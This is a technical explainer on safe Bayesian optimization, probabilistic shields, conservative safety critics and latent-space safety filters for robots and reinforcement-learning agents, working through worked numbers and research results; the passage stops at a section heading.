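Suppose a single noise-free measurement is one unit above the safety limit. The prior mean is at the limit, the kernel is squared-exponential with unit variance, and the multiplier is 2. Writing k for the kernel value between a new setting and the measured one, and counting heights from the limit, the lower bound is

k − 2√(1 − k²).

This is at least zero when k² ≥ 4(1 − k²), or k² ≥ 0.8. Since k² = exp(−d²/ℓ²), the variant permits settings up to a distance of

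d = ℓ × √(ln 1.25) ≈ 0.47ℓ.

The permitted distance is proportional to the length scale, so a length scale four times too long permits settings four times too far away. The table shows the effect on a dial where the correct length scale is 10. The last column gives the probability that the outermost permitted setting is unsafe, calculated with the correct length scale.

| Assumed length scale | Permitted distance | Actual chance of danger at the edge |
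|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 | practically 0% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 9.4 | 20% |
| 40 | 18.9 | 43% |

In every row, the model's own estimate of the chance of danger at the edge is 2.3%. A length scale that is too short causes safe settings to be blocked instead. With an assumed length scale of 2.5, the variant blocks a setting 3 units away that it would permit with the correct length scale.

A larger multiplier β only partly compensates for a wrong length scale ℓ. For a measurement one unit above the limit, the permitted distance is ℓ × √(ln(1 + 1/β²)). Raising β from 2 to 3 reduces this distance from 0.47 to 0.32 length scales. Cancelling a fourfold error in the length scale would require raising β from 2 to about 8.4.

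For settings far from all measurements, the prior determines the decision. With the prior mean at the limit, the lower bound is −2, so the variant blocks these settings. If the engineer had set the prior mean 2.5 units above the limit, the bound would be +0.5, and the variant would permit them without any evidence about them.

*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes the same effect of the length scale in antenna tuning. Changing the length scale widened the permitted region, which led to more exploration but raised the risk of trying unsafe settings.

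### The multiplier and the function norm

A multiplier of 2 places the bounds two standard deviations from the mean, a range that contains a single normally distributed quantity about 95% of the time. SafeOpt's bounds, however, must hold at every setting at once and throughout the run. Fiedler and colleagues tested the multiplier on 100 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each function and 100 noisy measurements in each data set. Although the model had the correct kernel and length scale, the true function left the bounds somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This count had a standard deviation of 3,882 across the functions, so the problem was much worse for some functions than for others.

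A sound multiplier depends on how large and how wiggly the function is. The measure for this is its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS norm. One can picture the function as a sum of bumps, each a copy of the kernel with its own centre and its own positive or negative height. If the heights are aᵢ and the centres xᵢ, the norm is

‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

With a unit-variance kernel, a single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Sharp changes make the norm much larger, because they require large positive and negative bumps that nearly cancel. A function that falls from +1 to −1 has a norm of at least √(2/(1 − k)), where k is the kernel value between the two points. With a squared-exponential kernel, this minimum is 1.4 if the fall spans three length scales, 2.3 if it spans one, and 8.1 if it spans a quarter of one.

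A function's RKHS norm depends on both the function and the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) gives the norm of sin(2πx) between −1 and 1 for three Matérn kernels: 4.5 for the roughest, 21.2 for a smoother one and 64.7 for the smoothest.

With noise-free measurements, the true function never differs from the model's mean by more than ‖f‖ × σ(x), so the norm itself is a sound multiplier. Noise adds a second term:

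β = B + (R/√λ) × √(ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ).

Here B is an upper limit on the norm, R describes the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured settings, I is the identity matrix, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The second term is never negative, so the multiplier is at least 10 for a function with a norm of 10.

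According to Fiedler and colleagues, every earlier implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb, typically a constant of 2, 3 or 4, in place of a sound multiplier. This invalidates SafeOpt's theoretical guarantee, though it doesn't necessarily make the algorithm unsafe on a particular machine.

### Broken limits in simulated runs

Fiedler and colleagues then measured how often SafeOpt broke the safety limit. They generated 100 one-dimensional functions with a norm of 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on every function. They calculated the slope limit L from the true function and added 10%, so an incorrect L should not explain the violations. When they used the formula for the multiplier, they set the accepted probability of failure to 1%.

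| Version | Runs that broke the limit, average | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 2.5 | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm guessed at 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz-only method | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

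Final performance is how far the value at the chosen setting lies above the safety limit, as a share of the best possible distance.

With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function. With the formula and a norm guessed at 2.5, it broke the limit in 1,338. With the true norm, it never broke the limit on any function.

The guess of 2.5 isn't acceptable even though its average failure rate is below the 1% target, because the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, with the 1% covering only unlucky noise. An engineer tuning one drone has only one function, which could be the one with a 13% failure rate.

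Fiedler and colleagues also tested a length scale four times too long, using Matérn kernels and the formula with a norm of 10. They report that 12.57% of all runs broke the limit, a figure missing from their table of results. The next sentence of the paper gives 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. An average can't be higher than this worst case of 9.43%, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong or describe something else. Both are far above the 1% target.

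The formula probably failed because a function's norm changes with the length scale. The value of 10 was correct for the original length scale, but a function with sharp changes has a larger norm under a longer one. The type of kernel mattered less. Performance was essentially unchanged when the researchers generated functions with a Matérn kernel and modelled them with a squared-exponential kernel of the same length scale.

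### Stuck at the starting point

Using the true norm prevented violations, but 30% of the runs never started. Doubling the assumed norm to 20 raised this to 68%. The researchers had chosen starting points inside the safe interval around the best setting, so the runs that never started were blocking safe settings.

A large multiplier can have this effect even at a setting the program has just measured. If the kernel has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.01, the model's standard deviation at that setting is about 0.1 after one measurement. A multiplier of 10 then lowers the bound by about 1 unit, and a multiplier of 20 by about 2. If the measurement isn't at least that far above the limit, the rule can't permit even the neighbouring setting. Repeating the measurement narrows the uncertainty, but the researchers' main comparison allowed only 20 trials per run, a realistic limit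 when each trial takes time and wears out hardware.

Guessing a very high norm is therefore impractical, and it is also hard to know which guess would be high enough. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit, except in trivial cases.

### Lipschitz-only safe optimization

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. It assumes a slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting a, it permits every setting x for which

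y − E − L × d(a, x) ≥ h.

The proof that x is safe takes three lines:

f(x) ≥ f(a) − L × d(a, x), because of the slope limit,
 ≥ y − E − L × d(a, x), because the noise is at most E,
 ≥ h, because of the rule.

The starting settings are safe by assumption, and LoSBO adds a setting only if it passes this test. As long as the assumptions hold, every setting it tries is therefore certain to be safe, not just highly likely to be. The kernel, length scale and multiplier now affect only how well the algorithm explores, so Fiedler and colleagues could use a multiplier of 2 without risking violations. In their tests, LoSBO had the best final performance and almost never got stuck.

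The slope limit still has to be right. The permitted distance is (y − E − h)/L, so an L four times too small makes this distance four times too long, as does a length scale four times too long. Suppose a measurement is 1 unit above the limit, the noise is at most 0.1, and the engineer assumes f changes by at most 0.05 per unit of the dial. LoSBO then permits settings up to 18 units away. If f can really change by 0.2 per unit, it could drop below the limit after about 4.5 units.

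L has the advantage of a physical meaning. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. But in the 2024 tests, the researchers calculated L from the true function, which an engineer wouldn't have. Estimating L during the run doesn't meet strict safety requirements, because the safe settings would have to be known before the data could be collected.

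If the noise limit E equals the largest possible noise, LoSBO may try a setting just above the safety limit and get a reading below it. The setting is safe, but the reading could trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents this, because every newly permitted setting is then above the safety limit by at least the largest possible noise. Fiedler and colleagues used the doubled value in their tests.

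LoSBO isn't guaranteed to find the best reachable setting. SafeOpt's proof doesn't apply to it, because that proof relies on using the Gaussian process to decide which settings are safe. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some unusual functions, although they didn't encounter any.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) compared a version of LoSBO with SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt for several safety limits. Neither method broke a limit in simulations with one, two and three tuning parameters and 100 runs per experiment. According to the paper, SafeOpt-MC's safety still depends on the choice of kernel and hyperparameters (the model's adjustable numbers, such as the length scale).

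### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers have kept the norm but tried to estimate it. The main difficulty is that a finite set of measurements gives only a lower limit on the norm. One can calculate the norm of the smoothest function through the measured points, but the true function might have a narrow dip between two of them, and so a much larger norm. That dip could also be the only dangerous part of the function.

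*PACSBO* (2024) proposed estimating the norm during the optimization and treating it as a local quantity, so that the algorithm can be less cautious where the function is smooth. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) developed a method with a statistical guarantee. It generates random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, calculates the norm of each, and takes one of the largest as its estimate. By their theorem, 130 random functions are enough to be 99% confident that the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 95%.

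The theorem assumes that the true function's norm behaves like one more random draw from the same list. The measurements determine some of the bumps in each random function, and the program draws the others at random, with heights between limits the designer chooses. If those limits are too low for the real system, the estimated norm can be too low as well. The method therefore replaces a guess about the norm with assumptions about what typical functions look like. Tokmak and colleagues used it to tune controllers in simulations and on a real inverted pendulum.

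Wenzel and colleagues instead estimate the norm by extrapolation. As measurements become denser, the norm of the smoothest function through them rises towards the true norm. For certain kernels, theory describes how fast it rises, so the program can fit a curve and estimate where it levels off. In one-dimensional tests with known norms, the basic estimates were within about 0.1% of the correct value, though sometimes slightly too low. A second algorithm is designed to give an upper limit. According to the paper, its estimates never fell below the true norm, but the published results include one that did, 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880.

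This method needs noise-free measurements on a dense grid across the whole range, with up to 513 points in the one-dimensional tests. It suits problems where measuring is harmless, such as replacing a slow but trusted controller with a fast approximation. In one such case, with a simulated chemical reactor, an error bound based on the estimated norm held at every point of a 100-by-100 grid. But a program tuning a real drone can't measure the whole range, because it doesn't yet know which settings would cause a crash. The method also doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel.

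### Bounds without a norm

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) does not use the norm. Its method generates many random functions that are consistent with the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as bounds. The unknown function can have sudden jumps, provided the random functions can too.

The number of random functions determines how reliable the bounds are. In an example with 1,000 possible settings, the standard theory required 21,338 random functions to give 99.9% confidence that the bounds contain the whole function with a probability of at least 90%. Most of them didn't affect the bounds, and a refinement that counts only the ones that did needed 674 in its final round.

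The researchers used the method to tune two controller parameters for a real Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm must keep upright. Over 20 iterations, the program improved the controller and never broke the limits on the angles. The theorem guarantees less than this, because it allows a risk of up to 10% at each iteration. Added over 20 iterations, that bound exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no useful limit on the chance of a violation during the run. The theorem also assumes that the real system behaves like another draw from the designer's random functions. For the pendulum, the researchers built those functions from Matérn kernels with a length scale of 0.01, so the method still includes an assumption about smoothness.

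*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) provides a guarantee that requires no smoothness assumption, but its conformal threshold allows a chosen, non-zero rate of violations.

### Choosing hyperparameters in practice

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 papers that used Bayesian optimization on real hardware. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues found that most practical applications of SafeOpt-type methods still set the multiplier to a constant such as 2 or 3. They think this often invalidates the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

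The review also concludes that safety depends heavily on the hyperparameters. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, programs often estimate the length scale from the data during the run, although the estimates can be poor with few measurements. Many safe applications instead fix it in advance, most commonly choosing a short length scale and a fairly rough Matérn kernel. These choices make false blocks more likely and false permits less likely. Research on ordinary optimization has partly moved toward longer length scales, because they have worked well in problems with many parameters. Using them in a safe optimizer would enlarge the permitted region.

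According to Stenger and colleagues, it isn't always clear how to set these numbers for a truly unknown system, and one study they cite reported safety violations caused by wrong hyperparameters. They say the slope limit in LoSBO isn't easy to determine either, and suggest using a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much small changes in the settings affect the results.

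## Pessimistic priors in shields and safety critics

In safe Bayesian optimization, a measurement at one setting also changes the decisions about neighbouring settings. A shield that counts outcomes separately for each action in each state doesn't share evidence in this way. A thousand safe steps east from one tile leave its estimate for a step north from that tile unchanged, so the prior alone determines whether it blocks an untried action. With a pessimistic prior, the shield treats an untried action as dangerous until data show otherwise. In some experiments, this caused false blocks and, unexpectedly, false permits.

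### A known map with unknown probabilities

Brorholt and colleagues study agents that know which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each outcome is. On an icy path, for example, the agent knows that a step forward ends either on the next tile or in the ditch, but not how often it slips. Their program trains the agent with Q-learning, which keeps a table of each action's estimated value in each state. It also counts the outcomes of every action, and every 1,000 episodes it uses these counts to estimate the probabilities and calculate a new shield.

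The shield permits an action if, after taking it, the agent could still keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at 5% or less. If no action qualifies, a backup rule permits every action whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest, so the agent always has at least one permitted action.

The simplest way to turn counts into probabilities is a smoothed point estimate. If an action has k possible outcomes and the agent has tried it n times, of which m led to a particular outcome, the estimated probability of that outcome is

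(m + w − 1) / (n + k(w − 1)).

The number w sets the strength of the prior. With w = 10, the calculation starts as if each possible outcome had already happened nine times.

A point estimate doesn't show how much data it rests on, so the researchers also use intervals. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive the margin on each side of the estimate from Hoeffding's inequality:

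η = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside the interval. Brorholt and colleagues adopt this method, but their default is a different one from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022). It begins with a wide interval and narrows it as data arrive, which usually takes fewer trials but gives no statistical guarantee.

Given an interval of probabilities, a robust shield uses the least favourable values and an optimistic shield uses the most favourable. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield permits it.

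### One action that has never failed

Suppose an action either succeeds or fails, has never failed, and is acceptable if its risk of failure is at most 5%. The table shows how many trials without a failure each method requires before it permits the action. The intervals start at the full range from 0 to 1. The updating interval has a prior strength of 10, and the Hoeffding interval has 90% confidence and is built around the observed frequency.

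| Method | Assumed risk before any trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed estimate, w = 2 | 50% | 18 |
| Smoothed estimate, w = 10 | 50% | 162 |
| Updating interval, robust | 100% | 190 |
| Hoeffding interval, robust | 100% | 600 |
| Either interval, optimistic | practically 0% | 0 |

With w = 10, the estimated risk after n clean trials is 9/(n + 18), which falls to 5% after 162 trials. The upper end of the updating interval is 10/(n + 10), which takes 190 trials to fall that far. The Hoeffding margin takes ln(20)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 600. If the Hoeffding interval is centered on the smoothed estimate with w = 10 instead, its upper end takes about 920 trials to reach 5%.

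Much of the Hoeffding method's caution comes from its formula, which is loose for rare events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are designed for yes-or-no outcomes. After n clean trials, the upper limit is 1 − (δ/2)^(1/n), which falls below 5% after only 59 trials at the same 90% confidence.

These figures are for a single action. To guarantee that all the model's intervals are correct simultaneously, the program must divide the accepted error δ among the uncertain transitions. With 2,000 such transitions, the action would need about 2,120 clean trials under Hoeffding's formula and 207 under Clopper–Pearson.

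The optimistic shield allows the action without any clean trials, but it can't block the action until it has enough evidence of danger. If the true failure rate is 20%, the lower end of a Hoeffding interval rises above 5% after about 67 trials, and by then the agent will have failed about 13 times.

### Self-confirming blocks

All of these methods approach the true probabilities if the agent tries every action often enough. But a robust shield can block an action before the agent has tried it, so the action's count stays at zero and the agent never collects the data that would correct the block. A wrong merge in a learned shield has the same effect. Brorholt and colleagues found that this can make learning fail in practice. The shield treats actions known to be risky from data the same way as actions with too little data, and may block large parts of the environment that are safe.

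The backup rule can make this worse. Suppose the agent has tried action A 100 times and failed 8 times, and has never tried action B, which fails only 1% of the time. The upper end of the updating interval is 18/110, or 16%, for A and 100% for B. Neither meets the 5% limit, so the backup rule applies and permits only A. The shield then falsely permits A and falsely blocks B, and further trials of A won't correct either error.

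They remedy this by having the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of steps. When they restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of their five tasks, this kept the agent from finding better routes. In some of the others, it made no significant difference to the reward because the first route was good enough.

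The shield gives no protection on about one step in 20 during training, and the random choice is as likely to fall on an action with a record of accidents as on one with no record. Exploring this way can also be slow. If a state has four actions, the agent picks a particular blocked action on about 1.25% of its visits to that state, so collecting 190 clean trials takes around 15,200 visits. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favouring actions with little data, or starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, but leave both ideas to future work.

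### Results in five tasks

The researchers tested 21 configurations in five simulated tasks and repeated each 100 times. In the aircraft task, a plane must keep its vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In antlion, an ant must get around a predator without slipping towards it. Sinkholes has several goals and holes. In crossroads, the agent chooses once between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In gravity, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later checkpoints are riskier.

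Agents trained without a shield received a penalty for accidents, but in some tasks the other rewards outweighed it. Their final controllers were unsafe in 40.1% of episodes in crossroads and 99.2% in gravity. With the default robust shield, these rates were 0% and 4.0%. The shielded rates in antlion and sinkholes were also below 5%.

The aircraft task was the exception, because optimistic shields led to safer controllers than the default robust shield, which left an unsafe rate of 8.3%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent first finds a mediocre route and tries it often. The intervals along this route become narrow, so it looks safer than routes with little data, and the shield then keeps the agent on it even if a safer alternative exists. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield relied mostly on the backup rule, which compares actions and therefore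 favours the one with the most data.

The interval between shield updates also affected the results. In aircraft, 12.9% of the final controllers' episodes were unsafe with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0% with updates every 2,000. In antlion, the average reward was −10.74 with updates every 250 episodes and 5.27 with updates every 1,000. One possible reason is that an early shield fixes the agent's route based on less data. In gravity, however, more frequent updates were safer, with an unsafe rate of 0% at 250 episodes and 8.2% at 2,000. The researchers found no interval that was best in every environment.

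Smoothing caused a different problem. In a sample run of antlion, the agent with a smoothed point estimate almost never left the area around its starting point, while agents with robust intervals found narrow paths to the goal. A likely reason is that the prior's pessimism compounds along a route. After 162 clean trials of each step, the estimated risk is 5% for one step but about 40% (1 − 0.95^10) for ten in a row. Lowering the ten-step risk to 5% would take about 1,740 clean trials of each step.

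### Lookahead as an assumption

The number of steps the shield looks ahead, h, is also an inductive bias. The calculation excludes accidents after step h, so even a robust shield is optimistic about later steps. The table shows how the default robust shield performed with different lookaheads.

| Lookahead | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Sinkholes: unsafe episodes | Sinkholes: reward |
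|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 3.3% | 48.50 |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 3.7% | 56.31 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 3.4% | 57.12 |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 3.7% | 56.35 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 3.7% | 57.05 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 3.6% | 57.18 |

In crossroads, the shield made no difference until the lookahead reached 100 steps, the length of the road. This suggests that most of the danger lies near the end. If the risk were the same at every step, a total risk of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step, and a shield with a lookahead of 12 would detect a 6% risk and block the road. A shield with a shorter lookahead than 100 detects the danger only when the agent has no other road to take.

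In gravity, each increase in the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. Much of the lost reward came from uncertainty about the probabilities rather than real danger. At the default lookahead of 100, the agent earned an average reward of 19.86 with an unsafe rate of 4.5% under a shield calculated from the true probabilities, compared with 8.27 and 4.0% under the learned robust shield. A longer lookahead adds up the real risk over more steps, but it also adds up the pessimism in each poorly measured step.

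In sinkholes, the lookahead hardly affected safety. Aircraft episodes last only 20 steps, so any lookahead beyond 20 gave the same result there.

### A risk limit for the whole run

Brorholt and colleagues' shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the agent faces ten choices in a row, each offering a tempting action that carries a 4% risk of an accident, with a safe way to continue afterwards. The shield permits the action every time, although an agent that takes all ten has a 34% chance of an accident. Heck and colleagues point out that standard probabilistic shields, which assess each step separately, don't guarantee any limit on the total risk.

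Heck and colleagues' own "pessimistic" and "optimistic" shields track risk over a run. The names refer to the shields' assumptions about how the agent would behave if events took a different turn, not to assumptions about the probabilities, which Heck and colleagues treat as known. In their tests, the pessimistic shield permitted only what a classical shield would permit, and the optimistic one blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

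*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines a limit on risk over the whole run with uncertain probabilities. Its shield gives the agent a risk budget, which the agent divides among the states an action might lead to. Suppose the budget is 10% and an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. The agent may plan for a risk of 4% in X and 16% in Y, because the average is 10%. But if the data show only that the probability of Y is between 40% and 60%, the worst case is 0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 4%, or 11.2%. This exceeds the budget, so the shield rejects the plan and the agent has to choose a safer one.

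The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld and Pacman. They compared it with a shield that treats raw frequencies as exact probabilities. With small and moderate samples, the raw-frequency shield often failed to meet the required safety level, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met that level, but their agents earned less. As the samples grew, these agents' rewards approached those earned under a shield with the true probabilities. With very little data in the slippery Pacman task, the intervals were so wide that the program couldn't build a robust shield.

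The evidence on safety is weaker than the theory behind it, because each measured rate comes from only 45 episodes, 15 for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 were safe, the true unsafe rate could still be about 6%.

This approach avoids self-confirming blocks because the program collects its data before the shield exists. It takes between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state from a simulator, where accidents do no harm. If it isn't known which outcomes are possible, the method also needs an assumed minimum probability for each possible outcome, because otherwise no number of trials could rule out an outcome that hasn't occurred yet.

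Galesloot and colleagues handle rarely tried actions differently. Their program learns from a fixed log and can't experiment. Where the log has too few examples of an action, the program chooses that action with the same probability as an earlier controller did. It improves on that controller only where it has enough data. Developers who use this default assume that the earlier controller was safe. Galesloot and colleagues add a robust shield so that the result doesn't depend on this assumption alone. In most cases, the shield prevented unsafe controllers and improved both the average and the worst results, particularly when data were scarce.

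### Conservative safety critics

Counting works only if the agent returns to the same states many times. A walking robot almost never does, so it needs a model that generalizes. One option is a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to failure. By 2020, researchers knew that neural networks trained on a limited log give unreliable estimates for actions outside it. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains the critic to be pessimistic about such actions.

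The critic Q takes a state s and an action a. Training minimizes

α × (average Q of logged actions − average Q of the agent's actions) + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

The target is 1 if the logged action led directly to a failure. Otherwise it is the critic's estimate for the next step, slightly discounted. The squared term fits the critic to the log. Minimizing the term in brackets lowers the estimated danger of the logged actions and raises that of the actions the current agent would choose in the same states. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

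The effect is easiest to calculate for a critic that stores a separate number for each action. Let π be the probability that the agent chooses an action in a given state, and β the share of that action in the log for that state. The part of the loss that involves this action is α(β − π)Q + ½β(Q − target)². Setting its derivative to zero gives

Q = target + α × (π/β − 1).

Suppose α is 0.1, 90% of the logged actions are "slow" and 10% are "fast", and the agent now chooses each half the time. The estimated danger of "fast" rises by 0.1 × (0.5/0.1 − 1), or 40 percentage points, and the estimate for "slow" falls by about 4 points. Averaged over the agent's choices, the critic overestimates the danger by about 18 points.

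If "fast" isn't in the log, the squared term doesn't include it, and each training step raises its estimated danger. In a neural network, weights shared with other actions limit the rise. Training doesn't raise the estimate this way for an action the agent never considers, however unfamiliar that action is. The loss also uses only states from the log, so estimates in new states depend on the network's ordinary generalization.

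During training, the agent proposes up to 100 actions, and the program carries out the one with the lowest estimated danger, even if none falls below a set threshold. This rule can also produce self-confirming blocks. If the agent keeps proposing an action that the program keeps rejecting, those proposals add nothing to the log, but the loss keeps raising the action's estimated danger. This effect fades only if the agent learns to stop proposing the action.

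### Why failures still occurred

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks, including driving through a maze with traps, pushing an upright block without toppling it, and walking on four legs. The critic reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task performance, though the results come from only four random seeds. Two of the other methods also eventually reached almost zero failures, but they took longer.

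Failures continued even with the permitted failure rate set to zero. The critic starts with no information about what causes failures and learns only from whether one has occurred, so some failures are unavoidable unless the researchers supply earlier data. The network's estimates are also inaccurate early in training, and raising the estimated danger of unfamiliar actions doesn't help if the network ranks those actions in the wrong order.

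The threshold adds to the problem. It is

(1 − γ) × (χ − F),

where χ is the permitted failure rate, F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight. If χ is zero, the threshold is zero or negative, so practically no action can pass. The program then nearly always uses its fallback and takes the action with the lowest estimate. A stricter setting can't make the agent stop and wait, and its safety still depends on the critic's ranking.

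The paper proves an upper limit on the probability of failure after each update, but it can be too loose to be useful. The limit includes the term √(2δ) × γ × ε/(1 − γ)², where δ caps how much the agent may change in one update and ε is the largest average change in danger that the new behaviour causes in any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, this term is about 14, while a probability can't exceed 1. The critic's overestimation enters the formula with a minus sign, so enough pessimism can lower the limit, but more pessimism also means more false blocks.

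### Later critics and safe fallbacks

More recent methods give the agent a safe way to continue when the critic rejects an action. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a safety controller in simulation, where the program can start from any situation. While the agent explores, critics estimate whether this controller could still prevent a failure after the agent's next action. If they predict it could not, the controller takes over. The program can make this decision pessimistically by basing it on, for example, the worst 10% of predicted outcomes.

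They also find that the smoothness of neural networks can cause a false permit. One of their critics predicts how many steps the safety controller needs to reach a safe region. The correct answer is finite for recoverable states and infinite for unrecoverable ones. A neural network can't reproduce this jump, so it may predict a moderate number for an unrecoverable state just beyond the boundary. They therefore add a second critic, trained on a continuous measure of how close the system is to failure, such as one a robot can calculate from its sensors. This critic relies on the assumption that states near a safe one are probably safe if they are far enough from any failure.

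*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that learns a model of the environment and explores optimistically inside it. On the real system, SOOPER adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes its next action and then hands over to a cautious fallback controller. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the budget is 25, the agent has used 10, and the model predicts another 12, the total without a penalty is 22 and the agent may proceed. An uncertainty penalty of 5 would raise the total to 27, which is over the budget, so the fallback controller would take over.

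An untried action is therefore acceptable if the fallback controller could handle the consequences, so the agent can collect data about it without waiting for a random exception to the rule. SOOPER was safer and performed better than the other methods in the researchers' simulated tests, and they also used it on a real robot system. Its safety guarantee assumes that the fallback controller is safe and that the engineer knows a slope limit and a limit on the system's RKHS norm, which are also hard to determine in safe Bayesian optimization.

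Pessimism about missing data also doesn't correct a wrong model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two critics. The first evaluates only states, so it needs a fixed model to predict where an action leads. The second evaluates the state and action together. When the real system differed substantially from the fixed model, the shield using the first critic either blocked too much or missed imminent failures, depending on the direction of the difference. The second critic was more robust to these differences.

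## What a compressed camera image hides from a safety filter

A robot with a camera can't count outcomes separately for each image, and even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Developers therefore train a neural network, the encoder, to compress each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent. A safety model that works on latents can generalize to new images, but it makes the same decision about any two scenes that the encoder compresses to the same latent, even if only one of them is dangerous.

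### Judging an action by its predicted latent

A world model combines an encoder with a predictor, which estimates the next latent from the current latent and an action. A robot can use the model to predict the results of a sequence of actions before moving. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter built on such a model. The filter is meant to prevent failures that are easy to recognize in an image but hard to write down as a rule, such as spilling an open bag of sweets.

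They labelled images by whether a failure was visible, and trained a classifier ℓ that gives a latent z a negative score if it shows one. The filter also has to detect failures that are not yet visible but can no longer be prevented, so it uses a safety value:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next latent and the maximum is over all available actions. Suppose the sweets are still in the bag and ℓ is 0.8, but even the best action leads to a latent with a value of −0.3. V is then −0.3, because a spill is already unavoidable. The researchers approximated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

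When a controller or a person proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent and calculates its value. If the value is above a threshold, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to a backup policy, a controller trained to keep the value as high as possible.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, but the classifier didn't detect the failure until step 28. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%. On a real arm, a deliberately poor controller spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it.

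Nakamura and colleagues had trained this filter only on red Skittles bags. It also prevented spills from green and purple ones, but not from bags of classic or peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the Skittles and M&M's bags as similar, while the predictor had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Gaps in the training data can also cause false blocks. When they trained a simulated car's world model on data with no right turns, the filter classified positions as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

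The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and it has no formal guarantee of safety. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) adds a safeguard that treats unfamiliar latents as dangerous, but this doesn't help when a dangerous scene has the same latent as a familiar safe one.

### Two scenes with one latent

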